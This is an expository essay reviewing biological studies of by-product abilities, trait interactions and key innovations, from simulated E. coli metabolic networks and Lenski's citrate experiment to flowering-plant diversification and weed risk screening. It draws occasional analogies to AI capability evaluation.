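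The gain is zero if the two abilities are independent, and negative if they occur together less often than by chance. The proteins ARID3A and E2F3 share only two sites, although E2F3 binds 2,372, and Wagner puts the gain at −5.4 bits. An organism would then be better off evolving the new site from a random sequence than from the old site. Among pairs of proteins that shared at least one site, the gain ranged from −5.8 to 7.5 bits. Wagner left out the 16 percent of pairs that shared none, for which the formula has no finite value, so the published range omits the cases where the old ability helps least.

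For the ten foods of central carbon metabolism, the gain was always positive, between 9.83 and 16.9 bits. Wagner's explanation is that, unlike short DNA sequences, all these networks share a core of reactions needed to make the building blocks, and they often need only one or two more reactions to bring in a new food.

However, a by-product can remain uncommon even after a large gain. About one network in 23,000 can live on glucose, compared with about one in 25 among networks that can live on alpha-ketoglutarate, which is a gain of 9.83 bits.

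The gain is also the same in both directions, but the chance of a by-product can differ. A third of the networks that can live on acetate can also live on glucose, but only 0.23 percent of those that can live on glucose can also live on acetate. A biologist who tested networks on acetate and assumed that those that failed could not live on glucose either would miss more than 99 percent of the networks that can, even though the two abilities are strongly associated. Testing on fructose instead would catch nearly all of them. As with proxy tasks, failing a test is good evidence that a network lacks an untested ability only if most networks with that ability would pass.

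### Predicting the by-products

A network that could live on one food was more likely to be able to use a second if fewer reactions separated the two, but distance and ability were only weakly related. Across Barve and Wagner's pairs of foods, the correlation between the number of reactions separating them and the share of networks that could use the second food was −0.42, where −1 would mean that greater distance always went with a smaller share. Glucose-6-phosphate is one reaction away from glucose, but 22.8 percent of the glucose networks could not live on it because they broke down glucose by a route that bypassed it. Among all the foods one reaction away from glucose, the median share of networks that could use them was only 21 percent.

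Broader biochemical similarity is a better guide. The amino acid serine and the complex sugar N-acetylneuraminate are both two reactions away from acetate, but of the networks selected to live on acetate, 89.6 percent could live on serine and 6 percent on the sugar. Serine and acetate belong to a group of foods that enter metabolism near the end of the pathway that breaks down sugars, so a cell has to run part of that pathway backward to make sugars from them. Most of the other foods are sugars or close relatives of sugars. Networks selected for one food in a group tended to be able to use others in it. Barve and Wagner found these groups by sorting the simulated results and then recognized them as known biochemical families, so the groups explain the pattern well but were not predicted in advance.

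Barve and Wagner made one real forecast. From their results for single foods, they picked 34 foods and predicted that networks able to live on all of them should also be able to live on the remaining 16. They then built 500 new networks that had to live on all 34. These could use 49.33 of the 50 foods on average, compared with 42.23 for networks that had to live on 34 foods chosen at random. By-products are thus quite predictable given a full table of which abilities accompany which. Barve and Wagner needed 25,000 simulated networks to fill in that table, and every food had to be included from the start.

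Selection for two foods at once usually brought more by-products than the sum of those from selection for each food alone. Barve and Wagner chose 100 random pairs of foods and built 100 networks for each pair. For 77 of the pairs, the average innovation index was higher than the sum of the averages for the two foods alone, and for 23 it was lower. The effect was stronger when the two foods came from different biochemical groups. Traits may not combine this way in whole animals and plants.

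### Simulated cells and living ones

All of these networks exist only in a computer, and the random ones have no living counterparts against which to check the predictions. The *E. coli* model that Barve and Wagner started from correctly predicted growth or its absence in 75.9 percent of 170 conditions, according to *Multi-Omics Driven Metabolic Network Reconstruction and Analysis of Lignocellulosic Carbon Utilization*. That is accurate enough to take the general pattern seriously but not to trust every individual result. Bernstein, Akkas and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating E. coli genome‐scale metabolic model accuracy with high‐throughput mutant fitness data*, traced some of a later model's errors to vitamins that the cells could probably obtain even though the experimenters had not supplied them.

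A cell also needs transporters, proteins that carry food in through its membrane. Barve and Wagner gave every network all the transporters it could need, but a real cell without the right one could not use the food, even if it had suitable reactions. They reply that 84 percent of the transporters in *E. coli* carry more than one substance and that transporters can change quickly. They also call their figures a lower bound, mainly because better-connected networks had more by-products. That claim is too strong, because the assumption about transporters raises the figures. Hosseini and Wagner's model also ignores whether a cell would switch on the enzymes it needs.

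Experiments on living bacteria support the general finding. In *Multiple Novel Traits without Immediate Benefits Originate in Bacteria*, Karve and Wagner (2021) let *E. coli* evolve for 100 to 200 generations in the presence of one of five antibiotics. They then tested the evolved bacteria in 236 environments, each containing a different growth-inhibiting substance. They counted an ability as new only if both of the evolved strains they tested could grow in an environment and neither of two ancestral strains could. Each antibiotic produced between 16 and 34 new abilities. Together, the five antibiotics produced 42 different ones, so the evolved bacteria could grow in 44 percent of the 95 environments where the ancestor could not.

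Some of these by-products are unsurprising, since resistance to one antibiotic often protects against similar ones. But 18 of the 42 environments contained substances that are not antibiotics. Bacteria that had evolved with azithromycin could newly withstand 22 substances, 20 of which attack the cell in a different way from azithromycin. For bacteria that had evolved with trimethoprim, the figure was only 3 of 13. Genome sequencing suggested that the mutations that protected against the antibiotic often produced the other abilities too. Such by-products may be especially common with antibiotics, because bacteria can resist many poisons at once by pumping them out of the cell.

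Karve and Wagner (2022), in *Environmental complexity is more important than mutation in driving the evolution*, then exposed bacteria to three or five antibiotics together. Bacteria exposed to more antibiotics gained more abilities that had not been selected for. A strain that mutated 22 times as fast as the normal strain did not gain more of them. The bacteria in the mixtures had evolved for about three times as long, but the relationship with the number of antibiotics remained after the researchers allowed for this. The evidence comes from few environments, only one of which contained all five antibiotics.

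Selection for one ability can also be followed by the loss of others, especially if nothing removes the mutations that damage them. Leiby and Marx (2014), in *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution*, measured how fast 12 bacterial populations from a decades-long experiment on glucose grew on other foods. After 20,000 generations, growth had sped up in 165 cases and slowed in 99. After 50,000 generations, it had sped up in 119 and slowed in 167. Most of these decreases were in populations that accumulated mutations much faster because their DNA repair had broken down. In the others, increases still outnumbered decreases by 80 to 52. The simulations don't show this gradual decay because they tested only whether a network could live on a food, not how well it would do so after thousands of generations without it.

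Similarity to glucose did not predict which foods the bacteria would get better or worse at using. This partly conflicts with the simulations, although Leiby and Marx mostly measured changes in existing abilities, not new ones. They also chose foods on which an earlier test had found declines, so their sample probably overrepresents losses. That test measured respiration instead of growth, and it found declines on nearly every food, even glucose, which the bacteria had clearly become better at using.

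Abilities may often arise as by-products without evolution often building on them. *Adaptive evolution of complex innovations through stepwise metabolic niche expansion* (2016) describes how adapting to one food made it easier for laboratory *E. coli* to adapt to another. It argues that a series of useful steps can account for complex new abilities without any step having a non-adaptive origin. Hosseini and Wagner say that they measured the potential for exaptation, and that it remains unknown how often evolution has used it.

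### Foods that were already on the list

Barve and Wagner chose 50 foods that *E. coli* was already known to live on, many of them because they were prominent. Hosseini and Wagner chose ten. Karve and Wagner used ready-made plates with 236 substances. Nobody selected for the extra abilities, but the researchers had a test ready for each of them before they began. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, these extra abilities would be on the evaluators' list even though the developer had not trained for them, and the evaluators would have found them.

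The abilities were also all of the same type. The innovation index counts foods, so it cannot exceed 49 in the larger study or nine in the smaller one. If one of the random networks could also have made a poison that killed neighboring cells, its index would have been the same. Hosseini and Wagner correctly point out that adding more foods could only have increased the number of by-products, but we still wouldn't know how many by-products of other types there were.

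These results strongly suggest that, at least in metabolism, selection for one ability often brings others with it. Whether the same holds for training AI models depends on how similar the two processes are. The studies counted only unselected abilities that biologists had already thought to list, and they don't estimate how many others there were.

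## Can a combination of traits give an advantage that no single trait gives?

In Barve and Wagner's simulations, selecting for two foods together usually produced more by-products than selecting for each food separately and adding the results. When the combined effect of two traits or mutations differs from the sum of their separate effects, biologists call it an interaction, or epistasis, and measuring each trait or mutation alone cannot reveal it.

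### Measuring an interaction

Let *f* be whatever result matters, such as the number of seeds a plant produces. Write *f*(0) for the result with neither trait, *f*(A) and *f*(B) for the results with one trait, and *f*(AB) for the result with both. The interaction is

*f*(AB) − *f*(A) − *f*(B) + *f*(0).

The last term corrects for subtracting the baseline twice, since *f*(A) and *f*(B) both include it. Suppose a plant with neither trait produces 10 seeds, a plant with A produces 12, and a plant with B produces 13. If the traits' effects add up, a plant with both should produce 15. If it produces 20, the interaction is 20 − 12 − 13 + 10 = 5. If it produces only 11, the interaction is −4, and the traits interfere with each other.

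Traits with a positive interaction can still be useful separately, and in this example each one helps a little. In a stricter case, *f*(A) and *f*(B) are both still 10 and *f*(AB) is 20. The whole gain then comes from the combination, so tests of either trait alone would find no advantage.

The size of an interaction also depends on the scale on which it is measured. A plant might produce 10 seeds with neither trait, 20 with A, 30 with B and 60 with both. The formula gives an interaction of 20. But A doubles the number of seeds and B triples it, so two independent effects that multiply would produce the same sixfold increase. On a logarithmic scale, the interaction is zero. Multiplication is often the natural baseline when a task has several steps that must all succeed, as in the invoice fraud. The strict case, in which neither trait does anything alone, is an interaction on both scales.

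The number of measurements grows quickly. Two traits give four combinations and three give eight. To find out what three traits do together that no pair of them explains, a biologist needs all eight:

*f*(ABC) − *f*(AB) − *f*(AC) − *f*(BC) + *f*(A) + *f*(B) + *f*(C) − *f*(0).

Six traits that can each be present or absent give 64 combinations. A breeder might grow all of them, but a biologist who studies the distant past can study only the ones that evolution produced.

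### Three traits of flowers

Donoghue and Sanderson (2015), in *Confluence, synnovation, and depauperons in plant diversification*, reviewed attempts to explain why some groups of plants have so many species. They saw researchers moving from explanations based on one key innovation to explanations with several causes, which a lineage acquires step by step. They proposed the word "synnovation" for a set of traits that interact to produce some consequence, and "key synnovation" if the consequence is a higher diversification rate. They used "confluence" for a sequence in which traits, environmental changes and movements to new regions come together along the branches of an evolutionary tree.

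The most ambitious test of a key synnovation covers all flowering plants. O'Meara, Smith and colleagues (2016), in *Non-equilibrium dynamics and floral trait interactions shape extant angiosperm diversity*, picked 500 species at random from a genetic database, in proportion to the size of each plant family. They kept the 464 that they could score for six traits with two states each:

- whether the flower has petals
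- whether its petals or other outer parts are fused
- whether it is radially symmetric, like a buttercup, or bilaterally symmetric, like an orchid
- whether it has many or few stamens, the parts that make pollen
- whether its carpels, the parts that hold the future seeds, are fused
- whether the ovary sits above or below the other parts

Of the 64 possible trait combinations, 31 did not occur in any sampled species, and more than half of the species had one of the five most common combinations.

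A full model would have needed 512 rates: a rate of forming species and a rate of extinction for each of the 64 combinations, plus 384 rates of change from one combination to another. A sample of 464 species is too small to estimate that many. O'Meara and colleagues instead divided the combinations into two groups, those with a particular trait or set of traits and all the others, for example "bilateral symmetry and few stamens" against everything else. They did this for every possible set of traits and fitted up to 30 models to each division, which differed in whether the two groups could have different rates. After they dropped the divisions with no species on one side, 19,657 models remained.

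In the best-fitting model, lineages with petals, bilateral symmetry and few stamens had a diversification rate of 0.064 per million years, compared with 0.038 for all others. O'Meara and colleagues call this roughly a doubling, though the ratio is closer to 1.7. They offer a plausible mechanism, in which a bilateral flower makes pollinators approach from one direction and having few stamens puts the pollen on one part of the animal's body. Together, these traits could make pollination so specialized that neighboring populations stop interbreeding and become separate species.

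The evidence that all three traits are needed is much weaker than the evidence that something about these flowers matters. Ten of the models held over 99 percent of the Akaike weight, a measure of relative support that rewards good fit and penalizes extra parameters. All ten included bilateral symmetry. Adding up the weights by the traits that define the fast group gives this picture:

| Traits that define the fast group | Share of total support | Rate inside the group | Rate outside |
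|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral symmetry alone | 48% | 0.057 | 0.037 |
| Petals, bilateral symmetry and few stamens | 29% | 0.064 | 0.038 |
| Bilateral symmetry and few stamens | 13% | 0.059 | 0.038 |
| Petals and bilateral symmetry | 9% | 0.058 | 0.038 |

The rates are those of the best model of each kind. The best single model uses the three-trait combination and has a weight of 0.274, but the best model with symmetry alone has a weight of 0.245. Models in which symmetry works only together with another trait have 51 percent of the total support, so the data support models with and without an interaction about equally. O'Meara and colleagues write that the effect of symmetry "hinges on the state of other floral characters", which seems too strong.

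These rates also do not give the terms of the interaction formula. The rate of 0.057 for symmetry alone is an average over all bilateral flowers, including those that also have petals and few stamens. The three-trait model assumes that a flower lacking any one of the traits has the same rate as a flower lacking all of them. It therefore assumes the strict kind of interaction and does not measure how strict the interaction is.

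O'Meara and colleagues checked whether 464 species were enough by simulating 136 million years of evolution under their estimated rates. Of 50 simulated lineages, 22 survived. They drew 464 species from each survivor and repeated the analysis. The key combination again had a higher rate, by 30 percent on average. This is good evidence that a sample of that size can reveal a real effect. The simulations don't measure how often the method would find an effect that isn't there, because they all had the effect built in.

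### Why such correlations can mislead

A year earlier, Rabosky and Goldberg (2015), in *Model Inadequacy and Mistaken Inferences of Trait-Dependent Speciation*, had shown that a simpler model of the same kind can often find effects that aren't there. Using a tree of living whales, they first found that small whales form new species significantly faster than large ones (*p* = 0.02). They then repeated the test with 400 invented traits that evolved at random along the same tree and had no influence on anything. More than 77 percent of these traits had a "significant" effect on the formation of species, compared with the expected 5 percent on simulated trees where every branch had the same rate.

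Rabosky and Goldberg found the same problem beyond whales when they repeated the exercise on 186 parts of the evolutionary trees of birds, fishes, amphibians, and lizards and snakes. They got a significant result in 61.5 percent of the 7,440 datasets with a meaningless trait. The number of letters in a species' Latin name was significantly associated with the rate at which new species formed in more than 69 percent of the trees for each group of animals, and in 60 of the 61 trees for fishes.

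The main cause seems to be that real trees contain fast and slow branches for many reasons, while the test compares only two explanations, that the rate is the same everywhere or that it depends on the trait. As LibreTexts' *Potential Pitfalls and How to Avoid Them* explains, both are wrong for these trees, and the second usually fits better because it at least lets the rate vary. The textbook adds that these are not false positives in the strict sense, since the first explanation was false too. That is correct, but a significant result still doesn't show whether a particular trait matters. Rabosky and Goldberg could not fully explain why even traits scattered at random over the whale tree gave significant results.

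It is also hard to isolate the effect of a trait that arose only once. If one ancestor acquired petals of a certain shape and left a thousand descendant species, every other feature it acquired at about the same time is equally associated with its success. The models can count those thousand species as many pieces of evidence when they are only one. An older method avoids this by comparing each lineage that gained the trait with its closest relative that did not, so that each origin counts once. If the trait has no effect, the chance that the lineages with it have more species in all six of six comparisons, or fewer in all six, is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3 percent. With five comparisons the chance is over 6 percent, so a trait needs at least six origins to pass the usual 5 percent standard. In a classic case that Rabosky and Goldberg describe, insect groups that eat plants had more species than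 their closest relatives in 11 of 13 comparisons.

Wasps, bees and ants show why it matters how many times a trait evolved. The narrow wasp waist and the stinger are plausible key innovations, but each evolved once and defines a single large branch of the tree, and *Key innovations and the diversification of Hymenoptera* calls the support for them equivocal. A return to eating plants, which happened separately in bees, gall wasps and others, was much more clearly associated with faster diversification. The waist and the stinger may still have made later innovations possible, but this kind of evidence can hardly establish that.

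O'Meara and colleagues answered the critique by saying that their combination arose many times and that they had compared many models instead of just rejecting the assumption of equal rates. The first answer is somewhat convincing. The second is weaker because, apart from chance, their models let the rate vary only with the six traits.

### Letting something unmeasured take the credit

Hidden-state models assume that each species has an unobserved trait as well as the observed one. The hidden trait changes along the evolutionary tree and has its own speciation and extinction rates. Biologists can then compare a model where the observed trait sets these rates with a model where only the hidden trait does. They attribute the differences in rates to the observed trait only if it explains the data better than the hidden trait does.

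*Detecting the Dependence of Diversification on Multiple Traits from Phylogenetic Trees* (Herrera-Alsina, van Els and Etienne, 2018) extended the hidden-state approach to several traits at once and reanalyzed seven studies that had used MuSSE, the method O'Meara and colleagues used. It found the original conclusions premature in five of them. The new method isn't just more cautious about everything, because it still detected the effect of the visible traits in most simulations where they had one. But the online textbook chapter *SSE methods* points out that, even with hidden states, a single change in a trait can be enough to give substantial support to the idea that the trait drives diversification.

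*Interaction between floral rewards and floral symmetry shapes diversification dynamics* (Graciano, Burin and colleagues, 2025) tested a two-trait combination and found a weaker result than the study of all flowering plants. It covered 110 species from the group of mostly Amazonian trees that includes the Brazil nut. Some have radial flowers that reward pollinators with pollen, while others have bilateral flowers that offer either pollen or nectar. The bilateral flowers have a hood that only a strong bee can push open, and any nectar is at the back of the hood.

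A model in which a hidden trait set the rates had 54 percent of the support, a model in which the combination of symmetry and reward set them had 33 percent, and a model with one constant rate had 12 percent. When Graciano and colleagues analyzed symmetry and reward separately, the constant-rate model had more support than a model based on either trait. In a further analysis, species with both nectar and bilateral symmetry had the highest estimated rates of forming new species. Graciano and colleagues describe the combination as "loosely associated with increased diversification", which is fair. The evidence is limited, though. Helmstetter and colleagues (2023), whose guidelines for such models the paper cites, recommend trees of more than 300 species where possible, and bilateral symmetry arose only once in the group.

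These trees also lack one of the four cases in the interaction formula, because no species in the analysis combined nectar with radial flowers. We therefore can't tell whether nectar needs bilateral symmetry to have its effect. Bilateral symmetry doesn't always speed up diversification. An earlier study cited by Graciano and colleagues found that in the protea family, bilateral flowers went with both faster formation of species and faster extinction, and the diversification rate hardly changed.

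Comparisons between living species make it plausible that combinations of traits can be key innovations, but they provide little proof that any particular combination is one. Experiments on microbes provide better evidence, because biologists can start many identical populations, freeze samples along the way, and test mutations separately and together.

### A virus that needed four mutations

Phage lambda is a virus that infects *E. coli* by attaching J, a protein at the end of its tail, to LamB, a protein on the cell's surface. In *Repeatability and Contingency in the Evolution of a Key Innovation in Phage Lambda*, Meyer, Dobias and colleagues (2012) grew the virus and the bacterium together in 96 separate populations. The bacteria soon evolved to make much less LamB. In 24 of the populations, the virus then evolved to enter through a different surface protein, OmpF, which the original virus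 could not use.

The new ability required four mutations in the gene for J. This is close to the strict case of the formula, with four parts instead of two. Viruses with too few of the mutations could not enter through OmpF, so a biologist who tested only for entry through OmpF would have got the same negative result from the original virus and from a virus one mutation away from the ability.

The four mutations could not have arisen together by chance in 24 populations. If each mutation occurred in one new virus in ten million, all four would occur together in only one in 10²⁸, and the populations could not have contained nearly that many viruses. The mutations could accumulate one at a time because they were useful for something else. They improved the virus's use of LamB, which mattered more once LamB was scarce. Burmeister, Lenski and Meyer (2016), in *Host Coevolution Alters the Adaptive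 Landscape of a Virus*, later tested six viruses from intermediate stages of this evolution. All six attached to the original bacteria much faster than the ancestral virus did, and for four of them the advantage grew after the bacteria evolved resistance.

So the individual mutations gave an advantage of their own, but a different kind from the one the combination gave. In Gould and Vrba's terms, the early mutations were adaptations for using LamB that became exaptations for using OmpF. Measurements of attachment to LamB would have shown that the virus was changing, but not that it was about to gain a second way into the cell.

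The bacteria's own evolution helps explain why the virus did not gain the new ability in the other 72 populations. Meyer and colleagues found that the bacteria could also evolve mutations that blocked the virus after it had attached. Where that happened, the new receptor was of little use, and the virus tended not to evolve the ability to use it. Whether the same starting virus gained the ability therefore depended on how its host evolved. Nürk and colleagues generalize this as *d* ~ *a*, *b*, *c*, meaning that the rate of diversification (*d*) depends on the physical environment (*a*), other living things (*b*) and the lineage's own traits (*c*). Any of these can be part of an interaction.

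### Thirty thousand generations without citrate

The best-known case comes from an experiment that Richard Lenski began in 1988 with twelve identical populations of *E. coli*. Each day his group moves a small part of each population into fresh liquid that contains a little glucose and another possible food, citrate. *E. coli* can use citrate when there is no oxygen, but not when oxygen is present, because the gene for the protein that brings citrate into the cell is then switched off. Microbiologists have long used this inability to help identify the species.

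Blount, Borland and Lenski reported in *Historical Contingency and the Evolution of a Key Innovation* (2008) that one population began to grow on citrate by about generation 31,500. It then became much larger and more diverse. The other populations did not gain the ability, although billions of mutations had occurred in each.

The ability may have taken so long to evolve because it needed one extremely rare mutation, or because it needed an ordinary mutation in a cell that already had the right earlier ones. Blount and colleagues tested this by reviving frozen samples of the successful population and letting them evolve again. They found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the original strain, and none among 9 trillion cells descended from bacteria of the first 15,000 generations. Bacteria from later generations produced citrate users significantly more often. Some change by about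 generation 20,000 had made the innovation more likely, long before any cell could grow on citrate.

*Genomic Analysis of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Escherichia coli Population* (Blount, Barrick and colleagues, 2012) then identified the final step through genome sequencing. The cell had copied a stretch of its DNA and placed the second copy next to the first, which put the existing but silent gene for the citrate transporter beside an existing switch that works when oxygen is present. The first cells to use citrate grew poorly on it, and further mutations improved their growth.

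At least one of the earlier mutations helped for an unrelated reason. Quandt, Gollihar and colleagues (2015), in *Fine-Tuning Citrate Synthase Flux Potentiates and Refines Metabolic Innovation in the Lenski Evolution Experiment*, found that this mutation changed an enzyme central to the cell's metabolism and improved growth on acetate. It also helped the first, weak citrate users survive. Once later mutations had made the cells good at using citrate, the mutation became harmful, and further mutations largely undid its effect. Measuring its value at any one time would therefore have been a poor guide to its value at another.

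The final step to citrate use interacted positively with some earlier mutations and negatively with others, so the earlier mutations did not build a steadily better foundation for it. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli Evolution Experiment Is Contingent on Maintaining Adaptive Potential until Competition Subsides*, put the final step into bacteria from many points in the population's history. It was already slightly beneficial in the original strain. But other mutations offered larger gains on glucose, and cells that had them would have outcompeted an early citrate user, which could have hidden its advantage. Some of the winning mutations then made the citrate step harmful. A citrate user was likely to succeed only after other mutations had reversed this and easy improvements on glucose had become scarce.

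### Selecting for citrate directly

In *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection Requires citT and dctA*, Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016) evolved citrate users far more quickly. They gave *E. coli* plenty of citrate and little or nothing else to live on, and left the cells in it for long periods. They isolated 46 independent citrate users, some after as few as 12 generations, and further improvements appeared within 100. The mutations were of the same kind as in Lenski's population, and bacteria without the transporter gene never gained the ability. Van Hofwegen and colleagues concluded that the long wait in Lenski's experiment was an artifact of its conditions.

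Lenski replied on his blog, in *On the Evolution of Citrate Use* (2016), that this did not refute his group's claim, which was about the conditions of the long-term experiment. Under those conditions, bacteria from late in one population's history produced citrate users more readily than their ancestors did. Faster evolution under a different and much stronger form of selection does not explain that difference.

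The two results are compatible. Roth and Maisnier-Patin (2016), in *Reinterpreting Long-Term Evolution Experiments*, suggested that extra copies of the transporter gene let cells start using citrate quickly but are easily lost. Long periods of selection preserve the copies, but the cells in Lenski's flasks had only a short time each day between running out of glucose and getting more. They took this as a reason to doubt that the earlier mutations mattered much. The frozen samples are evidence against that conclusion, because early and late bacteria gave different results in the same test. But Van Hofwegen and colleagues were right that an ability can look almost unattainable just because the environment doesn't reward it enough.

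After the first 30,000 generations of *E. coli* in Lenski's laboratory, an evaluator would have had hundreds of thousands of population-generations of evidence that the species could not evolve to live on citrate in air. Direct selection for growth on citrate would have shown almost at once that it could, much as better elicitation showed that GPT-4 Turbo's low score on software flaws understated its ability. But to select for that growth, Van Hofwegen and colleagues had to know which food to offer.

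## Can biologists tell in advance which new traits will matter?

Lenski's flasks contained citrate from the start, so the bacteria could benefit soon after they gained the ability to use it. Outside the laboratory, a new trait may make little difference for millions of years. Paleontologists call this delay a macroevolutionary lag. *Approaches to Macroevolution* (Jablonski, 2017) describes it as the time between the origin of a trait or group and the group's diversification or rise to ecological dominance.

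Some lags are only apparent, because a group that multiplies at a steady rate has few species for a long time, and missing fossils can hide when a trait arose. Other lags occur because the most striking trait was only one of several that the group needed, which Jablonski thinks likely for mammals and for most of the major branches of plants. In other cases the organisms had the traits they needed but did not diversify until a competitor died out, the climate changed, or they reached a region without strong rivals. Jablonski suspects that large diversifications often, and perhaps almost always, require changes in both the organisms and their surroundings.

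Many impressive traits never lead to diversification. Flamingos and anteaters look very different from their ancestors, but there are few species of either. Other groups diversified without any new trait that biologists can identify.

In Nautilus' interview *Where Does Novelty Come From?*, the paleobiologist Douglas Erwin calls a new trait a novelty and keeps "innovation" for a novelty that succeeds. He took the distinction from economic historians, who call something one can patent an invention and something that makes money an innovation. Grasses first appeared about 55 million years ago and were ecologically unimportant for a long time. They became dominant only in the Miocene, which began about 23 million years ago, over 30 million years after they appeared. A botanist could have described the first grasses in full without finding any sign that they would one day cover much of the land.

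Erwin also discusses potentiation, the earlier changes that make a later novelty possible. All animals have stretches of DNA that can switch on distant genes. According to Erwin, sponges and jellyfish have had them for 600 million years without using them, while insects and vertebrates use them constantly. When the interviewer asked whether biologists can identify potentiation before the novelty appears, Erwin answered "No". The citrate experiment fits this answer. Blount and colleagues could measure potentiation, but only because they already knew which ability to look for when they revived the frozen bacteria.

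### A famous jaw

The throat jaws of labrid fishes should be an easy test of whether biologists can recognize an important trait from its design. Labrids are a family of about 600 mostly reef-dwelling species, including wrasses and parrotfishes. Like many other fishes, they have a second set of jaws in the throat that processes food. In labrids, the two halves of the lower throat jaw have joined, a sling of muscle connects it to the skull, and the upper throat jaw has a movable joint. This gives a stronger bite and leaves the mouth free to specialize in catching prey. Biologists had long credited this jaw with the family's many species and ways of feeding.

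Alfaro, Brock and colleagues (2009), in *Does evolutionary innovation in pharyngeal jaws lead to rapid lineage diversification*, tested the part of this explanation about species numbers. If the jaw opened up many new niches, labrids should have diversified quickly at first and then more slowly as the niches filled. A dated evolutionary tree of 131 species showed no early burst. Species accumulated at a roughly constant rate, and the two clear accelerations came much later. One, in a group of wrasses, accounts for over 40 percent of labrid species outside the parrotfishes and happened about 30 million years after the jaw arose.

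Parrotfishes have a further modification, a throat mill that grinds up algae and coral skeletons. Lineages with the mill seemed to form new species about four times as fast as other labrids, but the difference came from two young genera. When Alfaro and colleagues left these out, the estimated rates with and without the mill were almost identical.

The two genera also have extreme color differences between the sexes, and a model based on color fitted the data better than one based on the mill. This is weak evidence that color caused the later bursts. The analysis used the simple kind of model that Rabosky and Goldberg later criticized, and it counted extreme color differences as present in these two genera and no others, so any other feature found only in them would have fitted equally well. The finding about the timing of the bursts is more secure because it does not depend on knowing their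 cause.

The jaw may still have mattered for what labrids eat and how their heads evolved. Wainwright and Price (2016), in *The Impact of Organismal Innovation on Functional and Ecological Diversification*, examined five feeding innovations within the family, including the parrotfish mill and a split lower lip that helps cleaner fish pick parasites off other fish. All five improved performance and changed how the fish fed. Most were not associated with later diversification in jaw mechanics, but some of the innovations occur in so few species that the test could easily have missed an effect.

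Wainwright and Price explain that selection favors a trait for what it does now, not for what it might lead to, so any later increase in diversity "may be highly serendipitous". A new trait can also close off opportunities. The labrid type of throat jaw crushes shells well but narrows the passage to the stomach, and fishes that have it evolve a diet of whole fish less often than their relatives do. An anatomist could probably infer both the stronger bite and the narrower throat from a specimen, but predicting how many species will descend from the fish also requires knowing what food and competitors will be present.

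### Waiting for a mutation or for an environment

Wagner (2017), in *The White-Knight Hypothesis, or Does the Environment Limit Innovations?*, asks whether the organism or its environment usually limits success. Wagner calls innovation mutation-limited if organisms lack an ability that their environment would reward, and environment-limited if they have the ability but live where it is useless. The title illustrates the second case by referring to Lewis Carroll's White Knight, whose horse wears anklets to protect it from shark bites.

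Suppose a microbe can live on 50 foods and its surroundings contain 10, with only glucose on both lists. The microbe has 49 latent abilities, which would become useful if the right food arrived. Mutations could also let it use the nine other foods already there. Both counts exclude shared foods, so latent abilities outnumber unused foods whenever the organism can use more foods than its surroundings contain. Wagner thinks that most organisms can use, and most environments contain, only a small fraction of all possible foods, so theory alone does not settle whether latent abilities usually outnumber unused foods.

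He has good evidence that latent abilities are plentiful. In *E. coli*, 37 percent of metabolic enzymes carry out side reactions, and the known side reactions could help the bacterium survive in 19 additional environments. Bacteria from 5,000-year-old permafrost can live on amikacin, a partly synthetic antibiotic that did not exist when the ground froze. Larger organisms have latent abilities too. Monterey pine is native only to a small part of the Pacific coast of North America, but it has invaded three other continents.

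The fossil cases are more dramatic but harder to interpret. Wagner attributes the late success of grasses to a drier climate. His other example is the lucinids, a family of clams that house bacteria that use sulfur compounds to make food. The family arose over 400 million years ago but became widespread only in the late Cretaceous, after mangroves and seagrasses had created sulfur-rich mud. (Wagner gives the delay as 200 million years, but the late Cretaceous began only about 100 million years ago, so the delay must have been more than 300 million.) Predicting the clams' success would have required predicting the seagrasses too.

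Wagner describes the evidence from all these examples as anecdotal, and doubts that better evidence is possible for fossils. The examples show that the environment sometimes limits success, but not that it usually does. For microbes, researchers could count the foods an organism can use and the foods in its surroundings, then compare the two, though the second count is much harder. Wagner treats the long wait for citrate use in Lenski's experiment as a case where mutation was the limit.

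### Screening imported plants

Moving a species to another continent tests its latent abilities, because its traits stay the same while its environment changes. Most imported plants do no harm, but a few spread widely and damage farms or wild habitats. Governments use screening systems to predict which plants will have an advantage in the new environment before allowing them in, and researchers have measured how well these systems work.

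The best-known system is the Australian weed risk assessment. *Relationship of alien species continues in a foreign land* describes the scoring and applies it to Australian banksias in South Africa. The assessment has 49 questions about a plant's biology, ecology, history and geography, such as whether it suits the local climate, whether it has thorns, and whether it or its close relatives are weeds elsewhere. Each answer is worth between −3 and 5 points. Assessors accept a plant with a total below 1, reject one with a total above 6, and look more closely at anything in between. They don't need every answer, and the banksia study required only ten.

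*Consistent accuracy of the Australian weed risk assessment system across varied geographies* (Gordon, Onderdonk and colleagues, 2008) compared tests of the system in New Zealand, Florida, the Czech Republic, Japan's Bonin Islands, Hawaii alone, and Hawaii together with other Pacific islands. On average, the system correctly identified 90 percent of major invaders and 70 percent of plants that had not become invasive. In the Florida test, *Predicting Invasive Plants in Florida Using the Australian Weed Risk Assessment* (2008), the same team scored 158 species. After a second round of questions about doubtful cases, the system rejected 92 percent of the invaders. It accepted 73 percent of the non-invaders, wrongly rejected 8 percent, and left 19 percent for further evaluation.

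These rates sound excellent, but their meaning depends on how many imported plants would become invasive. Let *b* be that share, *h* the share of invaders that the system rejects, and *f* the share of harmless plants that it rejects. Then the chance that a rejected plant really would have become invasive is

*hb* / (*hb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

Suppose 2 percent of plants would become invasive, and a government screens 1,000 with the accuracy found in Florida. The system rejects about 18 of the 20 invaders but also about 78 of the 980 harmless plants, so only 19 percent of its rejections are correct. Published estimates of the share of plants that become invasive run from 0.01 percent to 17 percent. At 17 percent, 70 percent of rejections would be correct, and at 0.01 percent, only about one in 870 would be. *Quantifying uncertainty in predictions of invasiveness, with emphasis on weed risk assessment*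 (Lonsdale, Pheloung and Caley, 2007) likewise found that the result depends heavily on this share. It also notes that the plants used to develop the system included far more weeds than ordinary imports would.

Rejecting plants can be worthwhile even if most of them are harmless. In the example, the government turns away a little over four harmless plants for each invader, which makes sense if one invasion costs more than about four times what the government gains from a harmless plant. *Agricultural Weed Assessment Calculator* cites an economic analysis in which the system saves Australia up to 1.8 billion Australian dollars over 50 years. Screening also lowers the share of invaders from 2 percent of all plants to less than 0.3 percent of those accepted, or at most two of roughly 717.

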